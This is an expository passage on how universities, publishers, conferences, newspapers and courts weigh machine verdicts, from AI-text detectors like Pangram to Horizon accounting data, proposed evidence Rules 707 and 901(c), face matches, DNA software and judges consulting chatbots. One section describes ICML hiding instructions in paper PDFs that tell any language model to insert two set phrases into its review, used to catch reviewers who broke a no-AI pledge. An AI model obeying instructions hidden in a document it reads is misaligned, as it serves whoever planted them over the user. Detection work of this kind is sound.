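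University procedures can create the same pressures. The penalty for a first offence may be a short workshop, while contesting the charge can take months and risk a harsher result. If Jana's lecturer offered her a workshop in return for accepting the charge, she might well take it, particularly if she believed the board would trust the score anyway. Another false flag could then make her a repeat offender. Rignol's complaint against Yale alleges that he came under pressure to confess, according to Crowell & Moring's *Ivy League Lawsuit Centers on Alleged Impermissible Use of AI in Academia*, though no court has ruled on this.

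Students may also admit to something different from the charge. A student who says "I used Grammarly" may mean that it corrected her commas, it rewrote her paragraphs, or she didn't know it counted as AI. Oelze and Newby disagreed about whether Newby had even said it. A board should therefore record the student's exact words and ask what the tool did before deciding whether that broke the rules.

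A confession is much stronger evidence if it includes something the board can check. If a student produces the chat in which a model wrote her essay, that settles the matter, whatever the detector's score. But if she only apologizes and agrees to take the workshop, the board learns little about who wrote the essay, and instructors should not count her case as a success for the detector.

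## Editors, publishers and AI verdicts

When a university punishes someone, a court or ombudsman can at least check whether it followed its own rules. Editors often have no such rules. Publishers seldom state how probable AI use must be before they act, and they usually offer the writer no hearing or appeal. This matters little when an editor turns down an unsolicited story, because the writer can send it elsewhere and nobody else hears of the suspicion. But if a publisher withdraws a book already on sale, readers are likely to treat the withdrawal as a verdict on the author. By then the accusation is often public, and the publisher is under pressure to respond within days.

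### Shy Girl

In February 2025, Mia Ballard self-published *Shy Girl*, a horror novel about a man who holds a woman captive as his pet. Hachette, one of the largest publishers in the United States, bought the rights, released the book in Britain that November and planned an American edition for spring 2026. Readers had already accused Ballard of using AI, both in Reddit threads and in a long YouTube video described in The A.V. Club's *Hachette yanks horror novel Shy Girl from shelves*.

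Max Spero, Pangram's founder, ran the detector test, which suggested that 78% of the text was AI-generated. The Week's *Shy Girl and the ‘uncertain new era’ of AI books* adds that the New York Times ran its own analysis with several detection tools and found gaps in logic, melodramatic adjectives and too many groups of three. The New York Times took its evidence to Hachette in March 2026. A day later, according to The Washington Times (2026), Hachette cancelled the American edition and discontinued the British one, which had sold 1,800 print copies.

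Hachette said it had done a thorough review. Thad McIlroy, a consultant quoted in Publishers Weekly's *While AI Discourse Rages, Publishing Has More Questions Than Answers* (2026), doubts that the accusations were new to the company, because online chatter is the main reason publishers buy self-published books. If he is right, Hachette could have investigated months earlier, when it had time to ask Ballard for her files.

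Ballard told the Times that she had not used AI. She said an acquaintance she had hired to edit the self-published edition had used AI without her knowledge, and that she couldn't explain how because she planned to sue.

The score is strong evidence that AI produced much of the book's wording, since Pangram almost never flags human prose in tests such as Jabarian and Imas's. But Ballard already concedes that the book contains AI text. The published text would get the same score whether she or her editor added the AI text, so the score is almost no evidence about which of them did.

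Light copy-editing with AI would be unlikely to produce a score of 78%, so on Ballard's account the editor must have had AI rewrite most of the novel. It is fair to ask how an author could miss that. A detector can't settle that question, but the manuscript she sent to the editor might. If a dated copy scored close to zero, it would strongly support her, and if it already scored about 78%, her account would be very hard to believe.

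Hachette may not have needed to establish who used the AI. It requires original work and asks authors to disclose AI use, so it could object to undisclosed AI text regardless of who added it. But who added it matters a great deal for Ballard's reputation. "My name is ruined for something I didn’t even personally do," she told the Times. Hachette could have said that the book broke its policy and that the publisher had not established who was responsible.

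### The Commonwealth Short Story Prize

In May 2026 the literary magazine Granta published the regional winners of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize on its website. Readers soon accused Jamir Nazir, the winner for the Caribbean, of having used AI to write "The Serpent in the Grove". Landymore writes in *Top Literary Magazine Offers Bizarre Response to Accusations* that Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton business school, reported that the AI detector Pangram rated the story 100% AI-generated.

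Granta had no part in choosing the winners, but its publisher, Sigrid Rausing, announced that "we showed Claude.ai the story and asked whether it was AI-generated". Rausing (2026) quotes Claude's conclusion that the story was "almost certainly not produced unaided by a human". She also quotes a more cautious passage, in which Claude said some details were too oddly specific for a model to produce unprompted and suggested that AI might have elaborated on a human core.

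Rausing's statement gives neither the model's version nor the full prompt, so nobody can repeat the test or measure its error rate. She warned that the AI critique might itself be biased, and she kept the story online until the Commonwealth Foundation reached a conclusion. But she still deferred to Claude by publishing the words "almost certainly" about a named writer without any check on whether it was good at this task.

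The Foundation, which runs the prize, relied on the writers' word instead. Its director-general, Razmi Farook, said that the judges used no AI checkers because the tools were "not infallible", and that every shortlisted writer had denied using AI. The Verge Today (2026) reports that she thinks the prize must operate on "the principle of trust" until someone finds a reliable method that also addresses the difficulties of handling unpublished fiction.

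A writer who had used AI would probably deny it too, so the denials are weak evidence. Pangram's rating could be wrong, but it is much stronger evidence. Farook's concern about unpublished work is a good reason not to upload every entry to a detector, but it no longer applied once anyone could read the story online. The best next step would have been to ask Nazir for drafts and talk with him about how he wrote the story. Landymore mentions that a LinkedIn page apparently belonging to Nazir praised AI and that his photograph looked AI-generated, but neither is much evidence of who wrote his fiction.

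### Solarpunk Magazine

Solarpunk Magazine, which publishes science fiction, ran two stories under different authors' names in its March 2026 issue. Other editors in the field told the magazine's editors that they suspected AI use in the stories, and were open about having used AI checkers. Solarpunk's editors consider these tools unreliable and unethical, so at first they took no action.

Solarpunk's editors changed their minds as other evidence accumulated, and concluded that one person had written both stories and had used other names elsewhere. This author had refused to discuss craft with editors or show them notes and early drafts, and did not reply when the magazine got in touch. The magazine removed both stories and sent subscribers a new version of the issue.

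None of this evidence depends on the wording of the stories, so it adds to a detector's result. Using two names without telling the editors broke the submission policy, which was enough to justify removing the stories. But honest writers use pen names too, and the refusal to show drafts bears more directly on AI use. One reader commented under the statement, though, that some writers start without notes and edit as they go, so they would have no early draft to show.

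The editors say they rely on their knowledge of writing and their conversations with authors. Nobody has measured how often editors who use this method accuse honest writers. In this case, some of the first suspicions came from AI checkers that other editors used, although these editors reject such tools.

### Detectors at journals and conferences

Solarpunk's editors could spend weeks on one author, but academic editors have far less time for each paper. Some reported that submissions had doubled or tripled in a year, according to The Chronicle of Higher Education's *AI Is Ruining Scholarship* (2026), so many have turned to software that can scan every submission.

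Some scans only measure a trend. The American Association for Cancer Research ran the AI-text detector Pangram on material that ten of its journals received between 2021 and 2024: 46,500 abstracts, nearly as many methods sections and almost 30,000 comments from peer reviewers. Slashdot's *AI Tool Detects LLM-Generated Text in Research Papers and Peer Reviews* reports that suspected AI text increased after ChatGPT's release. A few false positives hardly affect a trend measured across so many texts. Alexios Mantzarlis, a misinformation researcher, told the Reuters Institute that Pangram is probably solid at this scale but that he is "extremely worried about it being used in individual cases".

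Three large AI conferences have had to decide individual cases, and each chose a different method. ICLR used detectors only to select papers and reviews for closer reading. It promised to act only if a senior academic overseeing the reviewing found concrete evidence, such as false claims or invented references. This protects authors from false flags, because action requires a fault that others can verify, but it also lets through AI-written papers that contain no such faults.

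Some ICML reviewers had agreed to use no AI. To catch any who broke the agreement, the organisers hid an instruction in each paper's PDF telling any language model to include two particular phrases in its review. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026) explain in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* that software drew the phrases at random for each paper from a list of 170,000. This method caught 795 reviews by 506 reviewers, about 1% of all reviews, and a person checked each one. ICML then rejected 497 papers whose designated reviewer had broken the agreement.

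Finding both phrases is much stronger evidence than a high detector score. An honest review that happens to contain 20 phrases from the list would include 190 of about 14.4 billion possible pairs, so the chance that it includes the pair hidden in that paper is about one in 76 million. Across some 80,000 reviews, the expected number of accidental matches is about 0.001. The remaining risk is that a reviewer noticed the hidden text and quoted it, which the human check was meant to catch.

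Hidden prompts catch only careless reviewers, since anyone who knows about the instruction can remove it. They can show that a model's output got into the review, but not that the reviewer hadn't read the paper. In The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026), a critic, Atito, calls them a "poor mechanism" that leaves the larger problems of peer review unsolved. The penalty is also open to question, because a reviewer's co-authors lose their submission over a review they didn't write.

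In 2026, NeurIPS relied on Pangram, an AI-text detector, to assess submissions to its track for position papers, which argue for a view. The track allowed authors to use AI only for copy-editing and similar minor changes. A paper's score is the share of its passages that Pangram labels as AI. With Pangram's usual passages of 250 to 350 words, 42.7% of submissions scored at least 90%, but with passages of about 100 words, only 12.7% did. The organisers chose the shorter passages to avoid overstating AI use (NeurIPS, 2026).

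| Pangram score | Further condition | Papers | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% or more | None | 77 | No |
| 80% or more | An author had another rejected paper, or several solo submissions with at least one scoring this high | 79 | No |
| 50% or more | The authors declared no AI use, or made no declaration | 22 | No |
| 80% to 90% | None | 123 | Yes |

The organisers did more testing than any university described earlier. They ran Pangram on 159 papers from a similar conference in 2022, before ChatGPT, and none scored 50% or higher. By the 3/*n* rule, this supports a false positive rate below about 2%. They also had GPT-5.5 edit ten human passages in various ways. Pangram flagged none of the passages edited in ways they considered permissible, such as proofreading and light copy-editing. But with only ten passages, the true rate of flagging for any one kind of editing could be as high as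 26%.

The further conditions are harder to defend. If an author used no AI but her paper gets a false score of 60%, she will truthfully declare no AI use, and the third rule then rejects her paper without appeal. If she had declared some AI use, the same score would not have triggered that rule. The second rule counts one rejection as evidence for another, which is a mistake if the detector keeps misclassifying the same author's style.

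The right of reply is also limited to authors with middling scores. They had until 15 June to supply a version history showing that they had developed the content before using AI and had checked the text afterwards. The organisers argue that the research community should not have to sort out these cases, so they place the burden on authors, whereas the ombudsman for English universities places it on the institution. Placing it on authors is easier to accept here because they can submit a rejected paper elsewhere, but the organisers could have accepted version histories from all 301 author teams without changing any threshold.

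### The Dartmouth provost

In August 2026, Semafor ran the AI detector Pangram on guest columns in major newspapers. Pangram labelled a Washington Post column about AI cheating, by Dartmouth College provost Santiago Schnell, as 100% AI-written. In Semafor's article, *AI writing has already begun to appear on the opinion pages*, Schnell replied that he had written the essay from his own thinking and then used ChatGPT to refine a few arguments and check the grammar. Schnell, who is from Venezuela, added that detectors are biased against non-native English speakers.

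The student newspaper, The Dartmouth, then tested more of his work. Its article *Op-eds, academic articles by Provost Santiago Schnell flagged as ‘AI-written’* (2026) reports a median score of 96% for the pieces he had published that year. The detector rated his writing from before ChatGPT's release as human-written, according to ABC News' *Dartmouth provost resigns following accusations he used artificial intelligence for writing* (2026). This is good evidence against his objection, because if his English were setting off the detector, his older work should have set it off too.

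The comparison still couldn't show what he had used AI for. Other writers with high scores have given similar explanations. Luke Stoffel, a memoirist who openly uses AI, got 82% for an article he says he wrote himself, using AI only to fix the punctuation and debate the structure (Stoffel, 2026, *Confessions of an award-winning AI memoirist*). Since ideas and prose can come from different sources, a text may be both "AI-written" and the writer's "own thinking".

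Dartmouth's president appointed a five-member committee, which avoided this problem by not using Pangram. One of its main questions, according to Dartmouth's *Review of Concerns Regarding AI Use by Provost Santiago Schnell* (2026), was whether Schnell had followed his publishers' rules. The committee read his emails and the logs of his use of Claude through the college's account. He had asked Claude to review the manuscript of a chemistry paper as a referee would, correct the files and revise a figure. The journal required authors to disclose such use, and he had not done so. In October he wrote to the journal that he had used ChatGPT, but he did not mention Claude.

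The committee found that Schnell had used AI to "meaningfully alter his writing", had broken the policies of the journal and the newspaper, and had not been forthcoming. He resigned, and in Dartmouth's *An Update on the Provost Review* (2026), the president called the resignation Schnell's own decision.

The logs were far better evidence than a score because they recorded what he had asked a model to do. They did not establish who had the ideas in his papers, but the disclosure rules didn't depend on that. The committee's findings can't show how often he broke the rules, because the committee had about a month to consider at least 30 publications and concentrated on those where records already suggested AI use and the disclosure was missing or incomplete.

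The committee also reported that Schnell had withheld the logs of his personal AI accounts and had not met with it when asked. As in the Yale case, poor cooperation is a separate matter from authorship. The committee said it was not following Dartmouth's complaint procedures, so its findings became public without the formal process of a disciplinary case.

### What newspapers did with flagged columns

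Semafor's scan flagged 17 guest articles in The Washington Post as partly or wholly AI-written. The newspaper pointed to its rule that guest writers must confirm they haven't used AI, but didn't comment on the articles.

In *The Problem with AI Detector Companies*, Requarth quotes an account by James Taranto, an editor at The Wall Street Journal, who investigated three opinion pieces that a research paper had identified as AI-generated. When Taranto ran the pieces through Pangram's website, it rated one as fully human, one as 44% AI and one as 100% AI. The researchers' own database differed from both the paper and the website, labelling two of the pieces "mixed" and one "AI".

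Taranto concluded that such inconsistency discredits any accusation based on Pangram. That goes too far. Different versions, settings or copies of the text could explain the differences, and large tests on texts of known origin are better evidence of accuracy than three articles of unknown origin. But he was right to repeat the test before acting on the published label, and he also asked the writers. One said he never used AI, and another said he used ChatGPT to check grammar.

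### AI fact-checks

Newsrooms and platforms can also ask AI whether a claim is true. In such cases the reader often makes the final decision, and sees the AI verdict before forming a view. In 2024, DeVerna and colleagues published an experiment in which people judged political headlines with or without fact-checks by an early version of ChatGPT. The model correctly identified 90% of the false headlines, but its fact-checks did not significantly improve people's ability to tell true headlines from false ones, whereas fact-checks by humans did.

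ChatGPT's mistakes help explain this. When it wrongly called a true headline false, people believed the headline less. When it said it was unsure about a false headline, people believed the headline more, so even an uncertain answer could mislead. A newsroom that reports only how many false claims its system detects would miss both effects.

Current models are much better at this task, so they probably mislead fewer readers overall. But a lower error rate doesn't help readers notice the errors that remain, and it may give them more reason to stop checking. An AI fact-check is easier to verify than a detector score if it links to a document or a recording, because an editor can open the source and see whether it supports the verdict.

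In July 2025 the social network X began a trial in which AI programs could draft the notes that add context to misleading posts. A note appears only if users who normally disagree with one another rate it as helpful. This is a stronger check than one editor's approval if the raters consult the sources. If they judge only whether the note sounds convincing, raters with different political views can all accept the same error.

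## How courts admit and test machine evidence

Courts test claims more formally than editors do, mainly through cross-examination. A lawyer can ask an eyewitness how far away she stood and why she told the police something different, but cannot question a detector or a face-recognition program this way. The lawyer can question the person who ran the software, but that person may know only how to operate it. To test the output, the lawyer needs the software, its records and its test results, which often belong to the other side or to a company outside the case.

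Lawyers distinguish between *admissibility*, which is whether the court may hear a piece of evidence, and *weight*, which is how much it counts. The judge decides admissibility and the jury decides weight, though in a trial without a jury the judge decides both. Evidence must also be *authentic*, meaning that it is what the party offering it claims it is. If Jana's case reached a court, her Turnitin report would be authentic if Turnitin's software produced it from her essay, but it could still be wrong about who wrote the essay. Rule 901(b)(9) of the US Federal Rules of Evidence blurs the difference between authenticity and accuracy, because it lets a party authenticate the output of a process by showing that the process gives accurate results. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* discusses what would happen if the rule were repealed.

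A judge may admit doubtful evidence on the theory that the jury can decide how much weight to give it. But the jurors may not check it either, because they assume the judge already has.

### The Post Office Horizon convictions

The best-known case of courts deferring to a computer involved Horizon, which was accounting software, not AI. Fujitsu supplied it, and the Post Office installed it from 1999 in branches across the United Kingdom, many of them run by self-employed sub-postmasters. Horizon recorded transactions and calculated how much money each branch should have. When a branch had less, the Post Office usually held the sub-postmaster responsible. In England and Wales it could also bring its own prosecutions for theft, fraud or false accounting. Over about 15 years, the Post Office and other authorities prosecuted more than 900 people in cases based on Horizon's figures.

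Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required a party relying on a computer record in an English criminal court to show that the computer had been working properly, or that any fault had not affected the record. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended repealing the section, and a presumption that computers work correctly later replaced it. Sarah Sackman, then a justice minister, described the presumption in the UK government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) as "the computer is always right", unless someone can show otherwise.

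A prosecutor could therefore produce Horizon's figures without first proving that Horizon worked. The prosecutor had to prove this only if the defendant produced evidence that it might not have been working. The prosecution still had to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, but the presumption helped establish the most important fact, that money was missing.

The presumption is fair only if the defendant can get evidence of a fault. A sub-postmaster could see that her accounts didn't balance, but the Post Office and Fujitsu held the records that might explain why. In 2010 a jury convicted Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, of stealing about £74,000, and the judge jailed her while she was pregnant. Her lawyers had repeatedly asked for records of Horizon's problems. In 2021 the Court of Appeal ruled that the Post Office had failed to disclose what it knew about Horizon. The court also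 found that the Post Office had in effect reversed the burden of proof by treating a shortfall on the screen as a real loss that the accused had to explain.

Horizon's general reliability was also weaker evidence than it seemed. Suppose 12,000 branches produce monthly accounts and a fault creates a false shortfall in one account out of every 10,000. The software is right 99.99% of the time but still produces about 14 false shortfalls a year. If theft causes another 14, about half the shortfalls are false.

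Many sub-postmasters pleaded guilty, some to false accounting after the Post Office agreed to drop a theft charge. Their pleas, like a student's agreement to attend a workshop, could look like proof that the software was right.

In 2019 a High Court judge found that faults in the Post Office's Horizon system could cause shortfalls. The Court of Appeal then began to overturn convictions, but case-by-case appeals were slow. In 2024 Parliament passed the Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act, which quashed most of the remaining convictions in England, Wales and Northern Ireland at once. Ministers accepted that this might also clear some guilty people. By then it would have been very hard to establish who had taken money.

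The government asked for views on the presumption in January 2025. It proposed that any reform should cover software-generated evidence, including AI output, and gave "automated fraud or plagiarism detection software" as an example, so an AI text detector would presumably be covered too. The government wanted to exclude evidence that a device merely captures or records, such as text messages, photographs, breathalyser readings and reports of data extracted from phones. Without a limit like this, a revived section 69 could require proof about the computer behind every text message in a fraud or rape trial. But the boundary is unclear, because a breathalyser calculates its reading and some phone-extraction tools also analyse who a suspect's main contacts are.

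The call for evidence closed on 15 April 2025, and the ministry promised to publish a summary of the responses "in due course". The government that issued the call left office in 2026, and the official page still lists no outcome. The presumption therefore seems to remain in force.

### Proposed Rule 707

American federal courts have no equivalent presumption. Under Rule 702, a party that calls an expert must show that the testimony will help the jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, uses reliable methods and applies them reliably to the case. An expert who relies on an AI system has to meet the same test, but the rule does not clearly apply when a party offers the system's output without an expert. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), a panel of judges and lawyers that drafts changes to the federal rules, gives the example of a face-recognition result presented by a witness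 who merely "pressed the button" and does not know how the system works.

The committee responded by proposing a new Rule 707, which it published for comment in August 2025. National Law Review's *Decoding Proposed Rule 707* (2025) explains that machine-generated evidence offered without an expert would have to meet the same standards as expert testimony. The published text exempted "simple scientific instruments".

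The committee held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments, 59 of them by the deadline. Of those 59, three supported the rule as written, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it. The most common complaint was that "machine-generated" covered too much. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a group that litigates for free-market causes, pointed out that any computer printout is literally machine-generated. Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the American Association for Justice, a trial lawyers' group, also called the rule too broad.

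Other critics thought the rule would make matters worse. *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026), from the Washington Legal Foundation, argues that it would probably encourage parties to offer unreliable evidence. Lawyers could read a rule about AI evidence offered without an expert as permission to leave the expert out. Andrea Roth, the law professor cited earlier on machine testimony, replied that "the status quo already allows this", according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. Her argument is stronger on the law, because the published rule would have added a test where none clearly applies, but the rule might still have changed lawyers' habits.

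The Justice Department opposed adopting Rule 707. Its representative, Elizabeth Shapiro, told the committee that judges could already demand an expert and that the problem had not yet appeared in court. Nicole Owens, a federal public defender in Idaho, said defenders were already seeing machine-generated evidence. She distinguished between software that copies the contents of a phone, which may need no expert, and an AI tool that then searches the copy for patterns or infers relationships. The New York City Bar Association and the American Civil Liberties Union also said the problem already existed, especially in criminal cases.

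Neither side had a count of such cases, and the defenders' examples don't show how often they occur. Published court opinions probably understate the problem, because a defendant who pleads guilty after seeing a match never tests it at a hearing.

In May 2026 the committee decided not to advance the rule. It preferred a redraft that met several of the objections.

| | Version published in August 2025 | Redraft of May 2026 |
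|---|---|---|
| Evidence covered | Machine-generated evidence | Products of artificial intelligence |
| Expert to establish reliability | Not required | Ordinarily required, with other proof allowed in exceptional circumstances |
| Notice to the other side | Not in the rule's text | Reasonable notice required |
| Exempt | Simple scientific instruments | Facts that judges may accept without proof, such as distances on Google Maps |

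The committee had also considered requiring an expert in every case, either only to satisfy the judge or also to testify at trial. It chose a more flexible rule because validation tests and independent studies might sometimes establish reliability without an expert. Requiring one would give the other side someone to question, but the requirement would apply to both sides, and a defendant with little money would find it harder to meet than a prosecutor would.

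According to a note to the redraft, judges should usually consider whether the training data represent the people involved in the case, whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances, and whether someone can reproduce or audit the output. They should also consider whether independent evaluators and the opposing party can get access to the system, and how much the opposing party has learned about how it works. If nobody can explain how the system reaches its results, the judge should usually exclude those results unless an expert can show, for example through validation studies, that the system makes few errors.

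A good commercial detector might pass some of these tests. Independent researchers have evaluated Pangram on thousands of texts, and a university could run a disputed essay through it again. But a low error rate shouldn't be enough by itself if real offences are also rare, as the Horizon example shows. A casual question to a chatbot, with no record of the model or the prompt, would probably fail most of the tests.

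Another problem with the redraft is that once an expert has satisfied the judge, the party could show the jury the AI output without calling the expert again. The committee suggests that the judge might warn jurors not to assume that evidence is reliable just because a machine produced it. Such a warning may have little effect, since a similar instruction made no measurable difference in Skitka's experiments.

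### The October symposium and the hearsay alternative

The committee arranged a symposium for October 2026 to hear from technical experts and practising lawyers about the redraft and a separate proposal on deepfakes. The symposium doesn't seem to have saved either proposal. By early November, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project, amid worries about burdens on litigators and disagreement about how to define AI. Even if work resumes, no version will take effect soon, as Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that the rule was more than three years away at the earliest.

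The redraft uses a federal statute's definition, which covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set. The definition is a difficulty because it could include the Public Safety Assessment, which judges in Dane County used and which a person could calculate by hand.

Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, would instead extend the definition of *hearsay* to statements by AI, according to Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026). Hearsay is an out-of-court statement offered to prove that what it asserts is true. Courts generally exclude it but allow many exceptions. Bellin points out that no rule squarely stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was guilty, though the testimony would usually be hearsay if a colleague had told the officer the same thing. His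 change would let judges use the existing hearsay rules to decide which AI statements to admit.

The committee had considered hearsay and thought it a poor fit. The usual remedy for hearsay is to bring the speaker to court for cross-examination, which is impossible with an AI system. That does not defeat Bellin's proposal, because his rule would exclude such statements unless there is some other reason to trust them. Choosing the exceptions would be harder. Courts developed the existing ones for people, and some depend on assumptions about human motives, such as that patients tell their doctors the truth because they want the right treatment.

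Ontario may act sooner. *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* (Wilbur, 2026) reported that the province's Civil Rules Committee was drafting rules on AI-generated evidence and deepfakes and expected to have a text in November 2026.

### Deepfakes and draft Rule 901(c)

Rule 707 deals with evidence that everyone knows came from an AI system. *Judicial Approaches to Acknowledged and Unacknowledged AI Generated Evidence* (Grossman and Grimm, 2025) distinguishes this from *unacknowledged* AI evidence, such as a fabricated recording that a party presents as genuine. In those disputes, the court's finding about what happened may depend on whether AI made the evidence, much as Jana's case depends on whether AI wrote her essay.

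To authenticate an item, a party in an American court currently needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find it genuine. Testimony from a witness who recognises the people in a video can meet this low standard, even though a convincing deepfake would show recognisable people too.

Draft Rule 901(c) would set a stricter, two-step test for evidence challenged as a deepfake. The challenger must first produce enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that generative AI fabricated the item, at least in part. The side offering the item must then convince the judge that it is more likely than not authentic, or the jury will not see it. If the judge admits it, the challenger can still argue to the jury that it is fake.

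If a prosecutor offered a recording of a threatening phone call, the defendant's bare claim that it is a deepfake would change nothing. But if his lawyer showed that the file came from an account that also held several cloned voices, the prosecutor would need more than a witness who knew the defendant's voice. She might produce the phone company's records of the call or the phone that recorded it.

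The first step is meant to deny people the *liar's dividend*, the advantage of being able to cast doubt freely on genuine recordings. In *Huang v. Tesla*, which Mitchell describes, the plaintiff asked Tesla to admit that a video of Elon Musk discussing the safety of its Autopilot system was authentic. Tesla refused, arguing that someone famous could be the target of deepfakes. The judge objected that this reasoning would let any famous person avoid responsibility for recorded statements.

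Committee members disagreed about how hard the first step would be. Shapiro asked how anyone could meet it if deepfakes are undetectable. Daniel Capra, the law professor who drafts the committee's rules, replied that the file's origin on a particular device, or its place among other files, could reveal a deepfake. The committee's chair, Judge Jesse Furman, thought that a defendant might satisfy the requirement fairly easily, for example with a sworn statement that he was not the person in the video. If a sworn denial is enough, the first step will stop few defendants. But requiring more may leave an innocent person who has never had access to the original file with nothing else to offer.

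Detection software is unlikely to solve the problem of deepfakes in court. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Meta warned that deepfakes could pose a challenge to American courts. Evidence about where a recording came from and who has held it doesn't depend on detecting traces of AI.

The committee has kept 901(c) in reserve because few courts have faced the problem. Of 931 federal judges who answered a survey, only 15 had faced a deepfake challenge. Among the rest, 82% said they would require some initial evidence before considering such a challenge, and a narrow majority favoured changing the rules. Fewer than half of the judges surveyed responded, and the survey counted only challenges, so it would miss any deepfake that nobody questioned.

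A university should not copy the second step. Under 901(c), the party offering a disputed item must prove it genuine or be barred from using it. The same rule would make an accused student prove that she wrote her essay or face punishment.

### A wrongful arrest from a face match

In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop. A face-recognition program had matched a blurry security-camera image of the thief to an old driving-licence photograph of Williams. The police had then shown a set of photographs to a security contractor, who picked out Williams even though she had seen only the security footage and not the theft itself.

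Her choice was based on the same image that the software had used, so it was not a separate piece of evidence. If the thief resembled Williams on camera, she was likely to make the same mistake as the program. The police held Williams for about 30 hours before releasing him, and prosecutors later dropped the case.

A defence lawyer challenging the face match to Williams would have wanted the original image, the full list of candidates and the program's error rate on images of similar quality, since results on clear passport photographs would have been little use. Police could also have looked for evidence that didn't depend on his face, such as where he was on the day of the theft. When Detroit settled his lawsuit in 2024, it agreed that officers would no longer make arrests based solely on a face match, or on a photo line-up that directly followed one.

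### Access to DNA software

Williams's match was plainly wrong once someone checked it. DNA software can be harder to challenge because an error might change the likelihood ratio it produces without making the number look absurd. Laboratories use such programs when a sample contains a mixture of several people's DNA or too little DNA for older methods.

In New Jersey, prosecutors charged Corey Pickett with murder after a 2017 shooting, relying partly on a program called TrueAllele that linked him to DNA from items found near the scene. His lawyers asked to inspect the program's source code. Cybergenetics, which owns TrueAllele, said the code was a trade secret and that published validation studies had already shown the program to be reliable. It offered to let an expert look at the code only under tight restrictions. In 2021 an appeals court ordered access under a protective order, which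 lets the defence examine the code without making it public.

A validation study shows how often a program is right on the samples tested, but it may miss a fault that affects only unusual samples. Code review can find such a fault, though it may not show how much the fault matters in practice. In a 2016 federal case in New York, a defence expert gained access to a DNA program's code and found that it discarded some data in a way the laboratory had not disclosed.

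Validation also has to match how the laboratory used the program. The same year, in the murder trial of Oral Hillary, a New York judge excluded results from a third program, STRmix, because the laboratory had not validated it itself. STRmix had linked Hillary to the evidence, while TrueAllele had not. Without a way to investigate the difference, a jury would have had to guess which result was correct.

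### What a challenger needs

Source code would probably help Jana less than it helped Pickett. A detector's behaviour comes mostly from millions of numbers learned in training, and reading them wouldn't show her why it flagged her essay. She would learn more by running essays of known origin through the same version of the detector. The table lists what someone in her position would need, with reasons from cases already described.

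| What to ask for | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Version and date | Pangram's detector missed some text from new AI models until the company updated it |
| Settings, threshold and exact input | Far fewer NeurIPS papers got very high scores when Pangram used shorter passages |
| Validation in similar cases | A detector tested on English essays may behave differently on a translated one |
| Error rates for similar people and texts | A low average can hide a group whose honest work the detector often flags |
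| A chance to rerun the test | Pangram's website gave different labels from the researchers' own database for the same opinion pieces |

The student also needs this information before the hearing. If she first receives the score that day, she has no time to test it, which is why the redrafted Rule 707 includes notice. A university can often supply the date, score and submitted file from its own records. It may depend on the vendor for the rest, so it would be sensible to put a right to this information in the contract. If the vendor refuses, the university should give the score less weight, rather than treat the student's lack of evidence as support for it.

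Access to machine evidence is of little use to someone who can't pay an expert to interpret it. A university could reduce the cost by testing its detector once a year and giving the results to every accused student, so that they don't each have to commission a study.

### Judges who consult chatbots

The rules described so far cover evidence that one side offers in court. They do little about a judge who asks a chatbot a question in chambers.

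In 2024 Kevin Newsom, a federal appeals judge in Atlanta, suggested that judges might use chatbots alongside dictionaries to learn how people ordinarily use words. He made the suggestion in a separate opinion in *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance*, in which a landscaper wanted his insurer to defend him after a child was hurt on a trampoline he had installed at ground level. The dispute depended partly on whether the installation counted as "landscaping". Newsom asked ChatGPT, which answered that it did. His court ruled for the insurer on other grounds, so the answer did not decide the case.

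Newsom tried again a few months later in *United States v. Deleon*, where the question was whether a robber had "physically restrained" a cashier by pointing a gun at him. He asked three chatbots the question ten times each. Their answers differed in wording but were similar in general meaning, and he thought the variation resembled that among ordinary speakers.

This is a more defensible use than asking who committed a crime. Chatbots learn from huge amounts of ordinary writing, so their answers may be some evidence of how people use a phrase. But 30 answers from three chatbots are not like 30 independent answers from people, because the chatbots learned from much of the same text. The wording of the question can also affect the result. A survey of ordinary English speakers would help check the chatbots' answers, though it would cost more.

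A 2025 case in the District of Columbia involved a question closer to one of fact. The majority of an appeals court reversed a woman's conviction for leaving her dog in a hot car because the evidence did not show that the dog had suffered. A dissenting judge asked ChatGPT whether leaving a dog in those conditions would be harmful, and the answer was yes. He used this as a sign of what most people know, but it did not persuade the majority.

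Neither side had put that answer in evidence. If the prosecutor had offered it at the trial, the defence could have objected, questioned the prompt or called a vet. American judges may accept some facts without proof, but only if nobody could reasonably dispute them, and the parties can ask to be heard. A judge who relies on a private conversation with a chatbot bypasses these protections. When an expert witness relies on one, the other side can at least cross-examine the witness. CBS News' *Use of AI backfires on an expert witness at trial* describes an expert in a multimillion-dollar lawsuit whose use of ChatGPT to help create his report worked against him.

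Official rules mostly allow judges to use AI but discourage them from letting it decide cases. Interim guidance for US federal courts, issued in July 2025, cautions against delegating core judicial functions to AI and calls for independent checks of its output. Guidance for judges in England and Wales makes them personally responsible for whatever appears in their name and advises against using chatbots for legal research or analysis. In 2025, California required any court that permits generative AI to adopt a policy on it, but this requirement does not cover the work of judging, for which the state has only a non-binding standard.

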